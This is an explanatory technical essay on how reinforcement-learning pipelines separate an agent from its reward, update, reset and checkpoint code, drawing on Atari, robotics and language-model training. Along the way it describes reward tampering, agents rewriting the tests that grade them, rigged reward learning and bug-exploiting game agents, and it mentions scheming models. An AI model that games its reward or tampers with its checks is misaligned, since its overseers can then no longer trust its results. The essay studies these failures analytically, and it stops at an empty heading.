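# The Cartesian structure of machine learning training pipelines

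## What it means for training to place the agent outside its world

A training pipeline is all the code and hardware that turn the behaviour of a machine learning system into new weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to its input. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and reward, and everything it interacts with is called its environment. The mathematics treats the two as separate things that exchange a few signals. Researchers call this separation Cartesian, after René Descartes's division of mind from body. In practice, both run on computers, often in the same cluster, where other code computes the rewards, restarts the task, changes the weights and saves copies of them. How well the Cartesian separation describes a real training run depends on what the agent's actions can affect and whether training rewards or penalises the agent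 for affecting it. This is also relevant to what a trained agent represents about itself, such as its abilities, its hardware or the fact that it is in training.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes a loop in discrete time steps. At step t, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later, it receives a numerical reward, Rₜ₊₁, and enters a new state, Sₜ₊₁. If the agent sees only part of the state, that part is called an observation. The agent selects actions using a policy, π(a | s; θ), which gives the probability of action a in state s, given the weights θ. Training aims to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of later rewards, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count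 for less. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which end at a terminal state or a time limit. Each new episode "begins independently of how the previous one ended".

A Markov decision process, or MDP, collects all of this except the policy into a tuple (S, A, P, R, ρ₀, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and γ is the discount factor. P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of the next state s′, R(s, a) gives the expected reward, and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, divides the tuple into an environment, made up of S, A and P, and a task, made up of the reward, the starting distribution and the discount factor, so that one environment can be used for any number of tasks.

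The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a small example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. If it searches when the charge is low, the charge stays low with probability β. With probability 1 − β, the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The rewards for cans and a few more probabilities complete the definition of the problem.

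The tuple does not include the weights θ, which belong to the policy, and the state set {high, low} does not represent the memory chip that stores them. In this model, the robot can drain its battery but cannot damage its own policy, because P only describes transitions between battery levels. The learning method, which changes the policy based on experience, is not part of P or π either. Designers could include θ in the state, but they usually don't.

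### Dualistic and embedded agents

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what this leaves out. Alexei plays a video game. He interacts with it only through the screen and controller, and he can model the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the real-world environment she acts in. She is smaller than that environment, so she cannot store an exact model of it, and she is made of the same sort of parts, so events in it can change her. Her own choice of action is also part of the world she is trying to predict.

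Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. The best-known formal model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner. Embedded agents, like Emmy, lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same materials as everything else. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a stricter formulation, in which the environment's state fully defines an embedded agent and the environment's dynamics simulate it.

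The Cartesian boundary separates a dualistic agent from its environment. In Yudkowsky's (2016) account, *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, only sensory information crosses inwards and only motor outputs cross outwards, except that in reinforcement learning rewards cross too. His examples of violations are eating a psychedelic mushroom, which changes how the eater thinks as well as what the eater sees, and an agent dropping an anvil on its own head.

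Every trained program is physically an Emmy, an agent that is part of its world, because θ is stored in the memory of a machine that can break, but the mathematics of training describes an Alexei, an agent outside its world. Whether this description does any harm depends on how closely the engineers have made the program's actual situation match it.

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors. This boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not its knowledge, so an agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still be unable to set it. Sutton and Barto always place the reward computation outside the agent, even when it takes place inside the learner's body, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily".

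The rule that the reward computation must be beyond the agent's ability to change arbitrarily is a condition on how to state a problem. It does not prevent an agent from changing the file that holds the reward code. An agent that can influence the reward computation without fully controlling it also satisfies the rule. Designers have some freedom, too, in where they draw the line between agent and environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, pointed out that a pre-processing step can count as part of either one, and that this choice changes the problem's value functions, the estimates of expected return on which much of the theory rests. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line can move as an agent's control and understanding grow. Finding out what an agent can affect therefore requires examining the pipeline itself.

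### The four operations

Four operations in that pipeline matter here: the gradient update, the reward computation, the episode reset and checkpointing. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a technical report on software for training large language models, describes where they run in a current system. The system repeatedly generates rollouts (recorded runs of the current policy on a task), trains on them, and sends the new weights back to the machines that generate rollouts.

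The gradient update changes θ, and the agent's observations report neither the update nor how it is computed. For each rollout in a batch, the trainer computes an advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. It then shifts θ a small step so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable, usually by the policy gradient. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant, group relative policy optimization, which takes its baseline from other attempts at the same prompt. The advantage of an attempt is (r − μ)/(σ + ε), where r is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant. The update runs after every batch. In the asynchronous mode of RadixArk's system, new weights arrive while rollouts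 are still in progress, so the turns in one group of attempts can come from several versions of θ.

The reward computation assigns a number to a rollout, either at every step or only at the end. Gholipour and colleagues list several sources of reward for language models that reason: automatic checkers and executable tests, learned reward models for tasks that no program can check, and human preferences. The documentation for Gymnasium's *Env*, a widely used programming interface for environments, specifies that step() takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward, two flags for the end of an episode, and diagnostic information that may include variables hidden from the agent. All of this goes to the program that runs the loop, which passes on what the agent needs. The policy π(a | s; θ) does not take the reward as an input, although the textbook diagram shows an arrow carrying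 the reward to the agent. When a language model is scored at the end of a rollout, it has already stopped writing.

The episode reset puts the environment back into a starting state, usually with some randomness. Gymnasium requires a call to reset() before the first step and again after either end-of-episode flag, and leaves that call to "the user", meaning the person or program running the loop. Resetting is not one of the agent's actions. For language model agents, a reset often means discarding the whole environment. RadixArk's recipes for terminal tasks, for example, build a sandbox (an isolated container in which the agent's commands run) for each episode and delete it afterwards. *ME-VLM* (2026), which describes the training of a vision-language model, explains that this isolation stops side effects from leaking into other rollouts. The same RadixArk software can also point every episode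 at one long-running server, in which case isolation depends on how well that server cleans up after each episode. The agent sees nothing of a reset except the first observation of the next episode.

Checkpointing writes the weights to disk. Inkawhich (2018) explains in the PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models* that a file from which training can resume must also hold the optimizer's state, and usually holds the epoch and the latest loss. These additions often make the file two to three times the size of the model alone. A model that won't be trained further needs only its weights saved. Engineers set how often the code saves, and later load a file to restart a run, test the model or deploy it. RadixArk's system can pass snapshots to separate machines that evaluate them while training continues. The agent observes neither the saving nor the loading. If engineers return a run to last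 week's file, the restored weights do not reflect any training done since that file was saved.

Some of the four operations are closer to the agent than others. RadixArk lets outside developers attach their own environments, which may take over the episode loop, the recording of the agent's output and even the rewards. The core system always keeps the model, the weight updates and the optimizer. Reward and reset code therefore tends to run close to where the agent's actions take effect, and the environment that executes an agent's commands often grades them too. Update and checkpoint code runs in the trainer, which has its own processors in asynchronous mode.

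### Within reach, and credited

An agent's behaviour always affects its later weights. Supervised training uses a fixed set of examples, which the model's outputs don't change. In reinforcement learning, as Gholipour and colleagues explain, the policy generates part of its own training data, so each action that enters a batch helps to determine the next θ. If that were enough to breach the Cartesian boundary, every reinforcement learner would breach it constantly and the idea would be useless. Describing a particular pipeline therefore requires two narrower terms.

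An operation is *within reach* if the agent's actions can change it other than by supplying the data it is meant to process. For example, a grader is within reach if the agent can overwrite its file, but not if the agent can only submit answers for it to grade. An effect is *credited* if the training signal counts it for or against the action that caused it.

A school exam shows that whether an agent can reach the process that trains it and whether it is credited for an effect are separate questions. If a pupil writes better answers, she gets a better mark. The marking is out of her reach, and the effect is credited. Her paper also joins those of the whole year, which the exam board uses to set next year's grade boundaries. The board is supposed to use the papers, so its procedure is still out of her reach, but the effect is uncredited because she already has her grade. If she gets into the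 office and alters a number in the mark book before the reports go out, the marking is within her reach and the effect is credited. If she spills coffee on the answer key after the examiner has finished with her paper, the marking is also within her reach, but the effect is uncredited because it harms only the next class.

In the mark-book case, the training arithmetic does not protect against tampering, because a reward of 1 for passing the tests and a reward of 1 for rewriting them enter the advantage formula as the same number. In the coffee case, training does not directly strengthen or weaken the habit, so if a trained agent behaves this way, the cause is something else, perhaps earlier training or a habit that was rewarded on other tasks.

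The formulas also limit the credit an action can receive for its effects. An effect that appears only after the episode has ended changes no reward inside it. Discounting reduces the credit for delayed effects within the episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 1,000 steps after an action is multiplied by about 0.00004 in that action's return. Under group relative policy optimization, an action that raised the reward of every attempt in the group by the same amount would get no credit for the increase, because the group's mean would rise by that amount too.

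The definition of reach is less clear where the agent supplies legitimate data but can choose which data to supply. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Without changing any code, such an agent can steer the learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. The paper calls a learning process unriggable if it rules out this steering, and uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment. It proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds when the set of possible environments is large enough. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the stronger condition in terms of outputs, requiring that the expected result of the learning process be the same whatever the agent does.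 Strictly speaking, an agent that rigs its reward through the evidence it provides has not brought the operation within reach. It may still earn credit for the result, so a pipeline can meet the definition of being out of reach and still be unsafe.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses something close to the idea of credit when it distinguishes the influence that exists in the environment's objective dynamics from the influence that the training setup takes into account. It notes that a line of work tries to keep agents from being "aware", at training time, of ways to influence their reward functions. Such designs remove the credit, but the influence may remain physically possible, and an agent may still exert it by accident.

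### A different cut

Much recent writing uses "Cartesian" for a different boundary, between a deployed language model and the software around it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents in which a learned core produces text and an engineered runtime turns that text into effects. The runtime runs the tools, enforces permissions, stores memories, and controls when to retry or stop. The core receives information about these operations only when the runtime writes it into the core's input. The paper calls training "orthogonal to the cut". The same interface can be used with a model trained by next-word prediction, reinforcement learning, or a mixture of the two.

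Training can nevertheless weaken the cut between the model and its runtime. According to the paper, when developers reinforce a model on long sequences of tool use, rules for choosing tools, stopping and recovering from errors can move from the runtime into the weights. The model then controls more of what it does at deployment, but the training boundary stays where it was because the model has gained no access to its optimizer. Conversely, an agent may depend on its runtime for every tool call and still be able to edit the tests that decide its reward, through a single shell command permitted during training.

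## A game-playing agent in a simulator

A program that learns to play an Atari game is about as close as a trained system gets to Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei, the player who stands outside his game. It receives pictures and chooses joystick movements. In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A program can learn the game through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced and ran on 49 Atari games.

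### One iteration of training

PPO alternates between playing and learning. With the Atari settings of Schulman and colleagues, the policy plays 128 steps in each of eight parallel copies of the game, which makes a batch of 1,024 decisions. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) goes through the code for this.

The main program calls reset() once, at the start, and gets the first picture from each copy. After that, the layer of code that manages the copies automatically restarts any finished game and returns the first picture of the new game in place of the next picture of the old one.

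At each step, the policy network receives the last four frames, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. The network outputs a probability for each joystick action, and the main program draws one and passes it to step(). In *Gymnasium*, only step() can move the simulation forward (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024). *PPO Experiment with Atari Breakout*, an annotated implementation, runs each game in its own worker process, and the main process sends the worker the word "step" and the action. The emulator repeats the action for four frames and adds up the points.

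The same call produces the reward. A wrapper around the game replaces the points with their sign (+1, 0 or −1), and the main program stores the result next to the action. The policy does not receive this number, though Breakout's own score appears, blurred by the shrinking, at the top of its input images.

After 128 steps, the main process computes the advantages and updates the weights θ, making three passes over the batch. The emulator pauses during each update and then resumes play where it stopped, often with the ball in the air. The pause does not appear in any frame. Since 128 steps cover 512 frames, or about eight and a half seconds of play, θ changes many times during a long game.

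The published algorithm has no step for saving checkpoints. In *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks*, Liu and David (2026) compared 18 frameworks and described a separate checkpoint manager. The code that controls the loop calls this manager at preset intervals.

| Operation | Where it runs when games have their own processes | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| Episode reset | Worker process | The first frames of the new game |
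| Reward computation | Worker process | Nothing |
| Gradient update | Main process | Nothing, though its weights change |
| Checkpointing | Main process | Nothing |

Gymnasium can also run all the games one after another in the main process, which Towers and colleagues found faster for very simple environments because starting extra processes adds overhead. The emulator then shares a process with the network's weights, but the agent can't reach them because its actions are too limited. Breakout accepts four actions (do nothing, fire, left and right), and none of them can specify a file or a memory address.

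The word "agent" can mislead here because, in Liu and David's architecture, it refers to a component that contains the network, the buffer of stored experience and the learner that updates the network. The gradient update therefore happens inside this agent, but the policy, which is the only part that chooses actions, has no action that affects the update.

### The policy gradient

The mathematics of the update rests on the same separation. Let τ be the record of one episode, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and let G(τ) be its return. The probability of the record is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probabilities of every action and every transition:

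p(τ; θ) = ρ₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Training tries to raise the expected return, J(θ) = Σ p(τ; θ) G(τ), summed over all possible records. Only p depends on θ, so the gradient is Σ ∇p(τ; θ) G(τ). Because ∇p = p ∇log p, this sum is itself an expectation, which the trainer can estimate by playing:

∇J(θ) = E[ G(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ) ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, log ρ₀(s₀) + Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The first and last terms do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero. What remains is the REINFORCE gradient:

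∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · G(τ) ]

The dynamics P no longer appear. They still determine which records occur and how much reward each receives, but the trainer needs only recorded games and the network's own probabilities, not a model of the emulator. The same holds when the policy receives frames instead of the full state.

P drops out because the transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so their gradient with respect to θ is zero. This step assumes the Cartesian boundary. The assumption holds for Breakout, since the emulator never reads the weights. If events in the environment could copy, damage or react to the weights, P might depend on θ, and the formula would then be missing a term.

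Any quantity c settled before the program draws action aₜ also contributes nothing to the gradient on average. Its average contribution is c Σₐ π(a | s; θ) ∇log π(a | s; θ), which equals c ∇Σₐ π(a | s; θ), and this is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever θ is. Rewards from before the action therefore drop out, and the trainer can subtract a baseline without biasing the result. This leads to the form Schulman and colleagues start from, the average of ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · Âₜ, where Âₜ is an estimate of the advantage.

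All the records in J(θ) come from one fixed θ. After the batch, the simplest trainer sets θ′ = θ + αĝ, where α is the step size and ĝ is the gradient it estimated from the batch. The actions in the batch therefore affect the next policy's reward, but J(θ) does not include J(θ′), so an action gets no credit for its effect on the next weights.

PPO changes the details without changing this. It works with the ratio r = π(a | s; θ) / π(a | s; θ_old), where θ_old stands for the weights that played the batch, and maximises the average of

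min( r Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

Clipping removes the gain from pushing the ratio further than ε from 1. θ changes during the three passes, but the actions, rewards and advantages still come from θ_old. The program copies θ into θ_old and resumes play only after the passes are finished.

### A choice that pays after the update

Leaving out the missing term can reduce the agent's total reward. Suppose an agent plays two episodes, with one update between them, and chooses between actions A and B in the first. Action A earns 1, and the updated policy earns 1 in the second episode. Action B earns 0.9, but it leads through a part of the game whose frames are useful training data, and the updated policy earns 2. The totals are 2 for A and 2.9 for B.

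Let p be the probability of A, set by one parameter θ through the usual logistic function, and let p start at 0.5. Then ∇log π is 1 − p = 0.5 for A and −p = −0.5 for B. The expected gradient for the first episode is

0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.9 = 0.025

The number is positive, so on average the update makes A more likely. If the objective had counted both episodes, the sum would use 2 and 2.9 instead of 1 and 0.9. The result would be −0.225, so the average update would be nine times as large and would make A less likely.

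The second episode does not correct this. When the updated policy earns the reward of 2, the next update reinforces the actions of the second episode, but not the choice of B that made them possible, because that choice belongs to a batch the trainer has already used. Liu and David note that the kind of buffer PPO uses holds short stretches of play and discards them once the learner has used them.

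The result depends on several assumptions:

- The first action affects the second episode only through the weights. If it also left the game in a better position, and the return ran across both episodes, ordinary credit would apply.
- The rewards contain no bonus for exploring or for informative data. PPO's Atari objective does include a small term that favours more random policies, but it pays for randomness whether or not anything useful comes of it.
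- No outer loop, such as population-based training, keeps or discards whole training runs according to how well they end up.
- The gradient is an average over many samples. A single update can go the other way: without a baseline, one sample of B has a positive reward and makes B more likely.

Agents trained this way can still learn to explore well, either by chance or because exploring increases reward within the episode, but the gradient doesn't train them to become better learners.

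### How long an episode really lasts

So far "episode" has meant whatever the code restarts. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training could produce models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, distinguishes two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess, that the designers reward at the end and call an episode. The incentivized episode is the span after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise. Consequences beyond that span do not directly influence the gradients. A six-month training run, for instance, cannot have an incentivized episode longer than six months, though it may have a much shorter one.

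In Breakout, the natural unit is a game of five lives, but many PPO programs use a wrapper that marks each lost life as the end of an episode. PPO then sets the value of everything afterwards to zero, so the incentivized episode can be no longer than the current life. The game itself continues with the same broken wall. If a shot in the first life opens a gap in the bricks, and the ball scores through that gap in the second life, the shot gets no credit for those points.

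The difference can affect which strategies training finds. *Back to Basics* (2018) trained Atari players with evolution strategies, a method that scores many randomly altered copies of the weights and shifts the weights towards the copies that score well. In Q*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of platforms, one agent learned to jump off the edge when an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points to regain the lost life, so it did this repeatedly. Under the wrapper that ends an episode with each lost life, PPO would give the jump no credit for the extra life.

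Within a life, an action gets less credit for rewards that come later. The estimate of Âₜ weights a reward k steps after the action by (γλ)ᵏ, where λ is a second discount used only for assigning credit. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that weight halves about every eleven decisions. The batch does not include rewards that come after the 128-step segment ends, so the trainer replaces them with V, a learned estimate of the remaining return based on the current frames.

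On a strict reading of Carlsmith's definition, which leaves out influence that rests on predictions, the span for a single action would therefore stop at the end of the segment. That seems too narrow for PPO. V learns from rewards in later segments, and its estimates then give similar actions credit for such rewards in later games, so over a whole run training does push the policy towards scoring points late in a life. V cannot do the same for an action's effect on θ, because its only input is frames, which don't show the weights. An action can therefore earn credit for breaking a brick that helps nine seconds later, but not for an improvement to θ that helps nine seconds later in the same life.

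Carlsmith tests the distinction with a dilemma. Each day, an agent either takes 1 reward for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent, and each day counts as an episode. He reports that Krueger and colleagues ran this with simple agents in 2020, and that plain policy gradients learned to take the 1. He remains unsure whether training could also favor generosity. An agent that happens to receive 10 does better than expected, so training might strengthen whatever habits led to such days, including giving.

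The second cancellation above answers this for the exact policy gradient. The gift is decided before today's action, so on average it strengthens both actions equally and adds only noise. PPO's normalising and clipping make the cancellation approximate. The answer also does not apply to every algorithm. In the same experiments, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, sometimes learned to give. This supports Carlsmith's advice to examine the details of a training process, and to run experiments, before assuming that an intuitive episode is also the incentivized one.

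The incentivized episode also does not determine a trained model's goals. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of getting gold coins over all time. If both goals earn the same reward in training, the gradient does not directly favor the shorter-term one.

### What the game never shows

The worst thing that can happen to the agent in Breakout is losing the ball. This does not damage the network, which plays the next ball with the same weights or slightly better ones. No sequence of joystick movements can erase a layer of the network, fill the disk or switch off the machine, so the training data contains no such events. A policy that would avoid damaging its own hardware therefore behaves the same in the game as one that would ignore the danger, and both receive the same gradients.

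This is weaker than training the policy to believe it is indestructible. The training data contain no evidence either way, so the network's response to a threat to its own computer depends on chance or other training. Such evidence is also unlikely to enter the data by accident. If a game somehow crashed the main process, the unfinished batch would be lost, and the moves that caused the crash would not lead to an update.

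Simulators contain mistakes, and agents can find them during training. The best-known Atari case is another of the Q*bert agents in *Back to Basics*, which found a bug in the game. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such anecdotes from researchers, describes how the platforms start to blink and the points pile up. The trick was unreliable. The agent scored low in 22 of 30 test runs, which used the same weights but different starting conditions. One of the results for the game is 263,242 ± 433,050, about what eight runs near a million points and 22 ordinary ones would produce. For comparison, PPO averaged 14,293 on Q*bert in the tests by Schulman and colleagues.

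The agent did something the game's programmers had not planned, and training rewarded it. But it used ordinary joystick movements, and the reward code read the score as intended. In MDP terms, the bug is part of P, and the agent could not alter the reward computation. Another case in Lehman and colleagues comes closer to the scoring itself. Researchers were evolving controllers to minimise the force on an aircraft landing in a simulator, and the controllers exploited a numerical overflow in the calculation of that force.

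The Atari bug that comes closest to harming the learner is a game that never ends. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) removed the usual time limit on games and found that some could get stuck. This happened consistently in BattleZone, where more than 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game. A single unhandled case was enough to spoil a whole training run, because the stuck game never reset and kept producing worthless data. The paper fixed this by ending any game that went five minutes without a reward.

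So an agent that controls only a joystick can disrupt its own training, and a policy gradient would not fully penalize it for doing so. The moves that jammed the game would get less credit because of the points lost in that episode, but not because of the training time the jam wasted. Even so, the disruption harmed the learner only through bad data. The agent's play did not directly alter the stored weights, the optimizer or a saved file in any of these cases.

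## Robots that learn without resets

When a game of Breakout ends, the emulator starts another automatically, but a robot arm that has pushed a cup off a table can't carry on until someone puts the cup back. Research on reset-free learning, most of it in robotics, examines what happens to the standard methods when nobody restarts the task.

A reset erases the consequences of the agent's past actions. An agent that drops or breaks an object therefore loses, at most, the reward it could still have earned in that episode. The reset also frees an agent that is stuck, and it varies the starting state, so the agent practises more than the few situations it tends to reach by itself. A simulator can do this with one function call. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes how laboratories have reset real robots' tasks by having a person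 put the object back, adding motors to the apparatus or programming another arm to do it. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, produced the reset routines. For a task of plugging a graphics card into a motherboard, the generated program finds the slot in the camera image, grips the card, checks the grip by its torque, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position.

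### When the episode stops but the task does not

An episode can end in termination, when the task is over (for instance, because a walking robot has fallen), or in truncation, when the program reaches a time limit. Gymnasium reports the two with separate flags because they require different calculations.

Many methods learn V(s), the estimated return from state s, by moving it towards a target computed from a single step. If that step earned reward r and led to state s′, the target is

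- r, if the episode terminated;
- r + γV(s′), at every other step, including one where the time limit cut the episode short.

Using V(s′) in place of rewards that the agent has not yet collected is known as bootstrapping.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-state problem in which confusing a time limit with a termination can make the wrong action look best. In state A, the agent can stay put for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every step. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the time limit falls just after the jump. An endless stay in B is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so the target for the jump should be 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98. If a program treats the time limit as a termination, it uses a target of 1 instead, which makes jumping look better than staying in A.

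If the job does end at the time limit, however, 1 is correct, and the best policy is to wait in A and jump at the last moment. To learn this, the agent has to observe how much time remains, because the same state is worth different amounts early and late. When Pardo and colleagues gave that information to the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end of the episode, which gained some distance and carried no penalty for the fall.

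Treating a time limit as a termination can also hide rewards that lie beyond the limit. In a grid world from the same paper, one goal pays 50, another pays 20, each move costs 1, and episodes last three steps. From a cell one move from the 20 goal and four moves from the 50 goal, heading for the 50 goal is worth 44.6 with the correct targets, and stepping onto the 20 goal is worth 19. If the program treats time limits as terminations, a third of the updates in cells away from the goals leave out future rewards. The value of heading for the 50 goal then drops to 12.0, so the agent goes to the 20 goal instead.

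A Hopper trained with the correct targets in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found large improvements from using these targets, particularly for simulated robots that often reach the time limit.

Bootstrapping at a time limit therefore extends Carlsmith's incentivized episode past the reset. The agent is penalized for falling into a trap just before the reset, even though the program will restart the task before the agent has to stay there. But V can only learn that the trap is worth −100 from other episodes in which the agent fell in well before the time limit.

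### Scoring a learner that nobody restarts

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gave reset-free learning a common formalism and a set of simulated test tasks called EARL. The program draws a starting state only once. A learning algorithm 𝔸 takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action aₜ and a policy πₜ, which is its current best guess at how to do the task. The action can differ from the one πₜ would choose. For example, a robot learning to close a door has to open it again to practise, although opening it is not part of the task.

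The formalism scores the algorithm in two ways. The deployed evaluation tests πₜ in ordinary episodes from the usual starting states and adds up its shortfall from the best policy π*:

D(𝔸) = Σₜ [ J(π*) − J(πₜ) ]

A lower score is better. The continuing evaluation ignores πₜ and takes the average reward that the agent collects over its whole life:

C(𝔸) = lim (1/h) E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_h ], as h → ∞

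The second measure, C(𝔸), spans all the weight updates, so unlike the policy gradient, it counts increases in later rewards that come from better weights. But researchers use C(𝔸) to compare algorithms, and the agents in EARL do not train on it.

Most real set-ups allow a person to reset the robot occasionally. To model this, Sharma and colleagues replace the environment's dynamics p with (1 − ε)p + ερ, where ρ is the distribution of starting states. At each step, the environment restarts with probability ε, or once every 1/ε steps on average. Ordinary benchmarks restart every 100 to 1,000 steps. Human resets every few hours or days correspond to a restart every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

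Standard algorithms performed worse as resets became rarer. Sharma and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a common method that learns from stored experience, on a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish, with resets anywhere from every 1,000 to every 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply in both tasks, which is surprising for the cheetah because it only has to run along an endless plane. The researchers attribute the drop to bootstrapping, in which each value estimate depends on the next one. Without resets, this chain of estimates can extend over 100,000 steps. When they broke the chain by using the reward r alone as the target at every thousandth step, the cheetah's performance recovered. Pardo and colleagues warn against this target because it is biased, but here the bias did less harm than the instability. The change did not restore performance on the fish task, where the fish has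 to reach a goal and then get away from it before it can practise again.

### A policy that undoes the task

A method from 2017 gives this job of getting back to a second policy. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a forward policy, which earns the task's reward, and a reset policy, which earns reward for returning to states like the initial ones. They take turns as follows:

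1. The forward policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The program looks up Q_reset(s, a), the return that the reset policy could expect after that action. If the reward for resetting is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this is roughly the probability of getting back.
3. If the value is below a threshold, Q_min, the program discards the action and hands control to the reset policy. This is an early abort.
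4. Otherwise the action goes ahead, and the forward policy continues until its step limit.
5. The reset policy then tries to return to a starting state. If it fails N times in a row, the program calls for a hard reset, which on a real robot would mean a person.

Both policies learn from the experience. As the reset policy improves, Q_reset rises for more states, and the forward policy can explore further. In a small grid world with inescapable cells, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 percent without lengthening training. In a simulated pushing task where the arm could knock the puck out of reach, the method matched ordinary training with half as many hard resets. In a task where a simulated cheetah could run off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a higher reward.

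EARL later tested forward-backward learning, the general form of this idea, against other methods. The scores below, out of 1, are for the final deployed policy in three manipulation tasks. Every method except the one in the last row had at least 100,000 steps between resets.

| Method | Mug to a target | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
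| Forward-backward | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward policy plus a policy that seeks novel states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Curriculum of starting states | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary learning with frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The continuing evaluation ranked the methods differently. On the door task, ordinary learning collected an average reward of 0.373 per step and forward-backward learning only 0.329, although ordinary learning produced a useless policy and forward-backward learning a perfect one. An agent that is never reset can reach the goal and stay there collecting reward, so it gets little practice at reaching it.

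Where reset-free training worked, it produced more robust policies. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from random positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4 percent of its performance, the forward-backward policy 14.3 percent and the curriculum policy 2 percent. The agents trained without resets had visited more of the state space, which made the task harder to learn but prepared them for more starting positions.

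### Tasks that reset each other, and a single life

Learning a single policy that undoes everything can be harder than learning the task itself. Gupta and colleagues split the work into several tasks, each of which leaves the object where another can begin. Their robot hand had to turn an object held in its palm. If it dropped the object, a recentring policy pushed it back to the middle of the table, a pickup policy lifted it, and a flipping policy turned it up into the palm, ready for another try. Every T steps, a hand-written task graph selects which policy to run based on the current state. Each policy trains on its own reward and its own buffer of experience. If the pickup fails, the graph selects recentring again. The 16-joint hand, mounted on a six-joint arm, trained this way for more than 60 hours without interruption.

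Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Live Once*, removed the repeated attempts as well. In single-life reinforcement learning, the agent gets one long trial that ends when it completes the task. It starts with data from a related setting, such as the same building before a fire, and keeps updating its weights during the trial. Recovering from unfamiliar states is hard because the task may give no reward until the end. Chen and colleagues therefore train a classifier to tell the earlier data from the agent's current experience, and use its output as an extra reward. They weight each earlier state by exp(Q − b), where Q is its estimated value and b is the value of the agent's present state. The extra reward thus guides the agent towards familiar states that are better than its present one. In four simulated domains, the method was 20 to 60 percent more successful than the alternatives.

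The "life" is less final than it sounds, because the method assumes that the agent can escape every state except success and so can recover from any mistake. The starting weights also remain on file, so experimenters can load them and run the trial again.

### Reset-free robots in 2026

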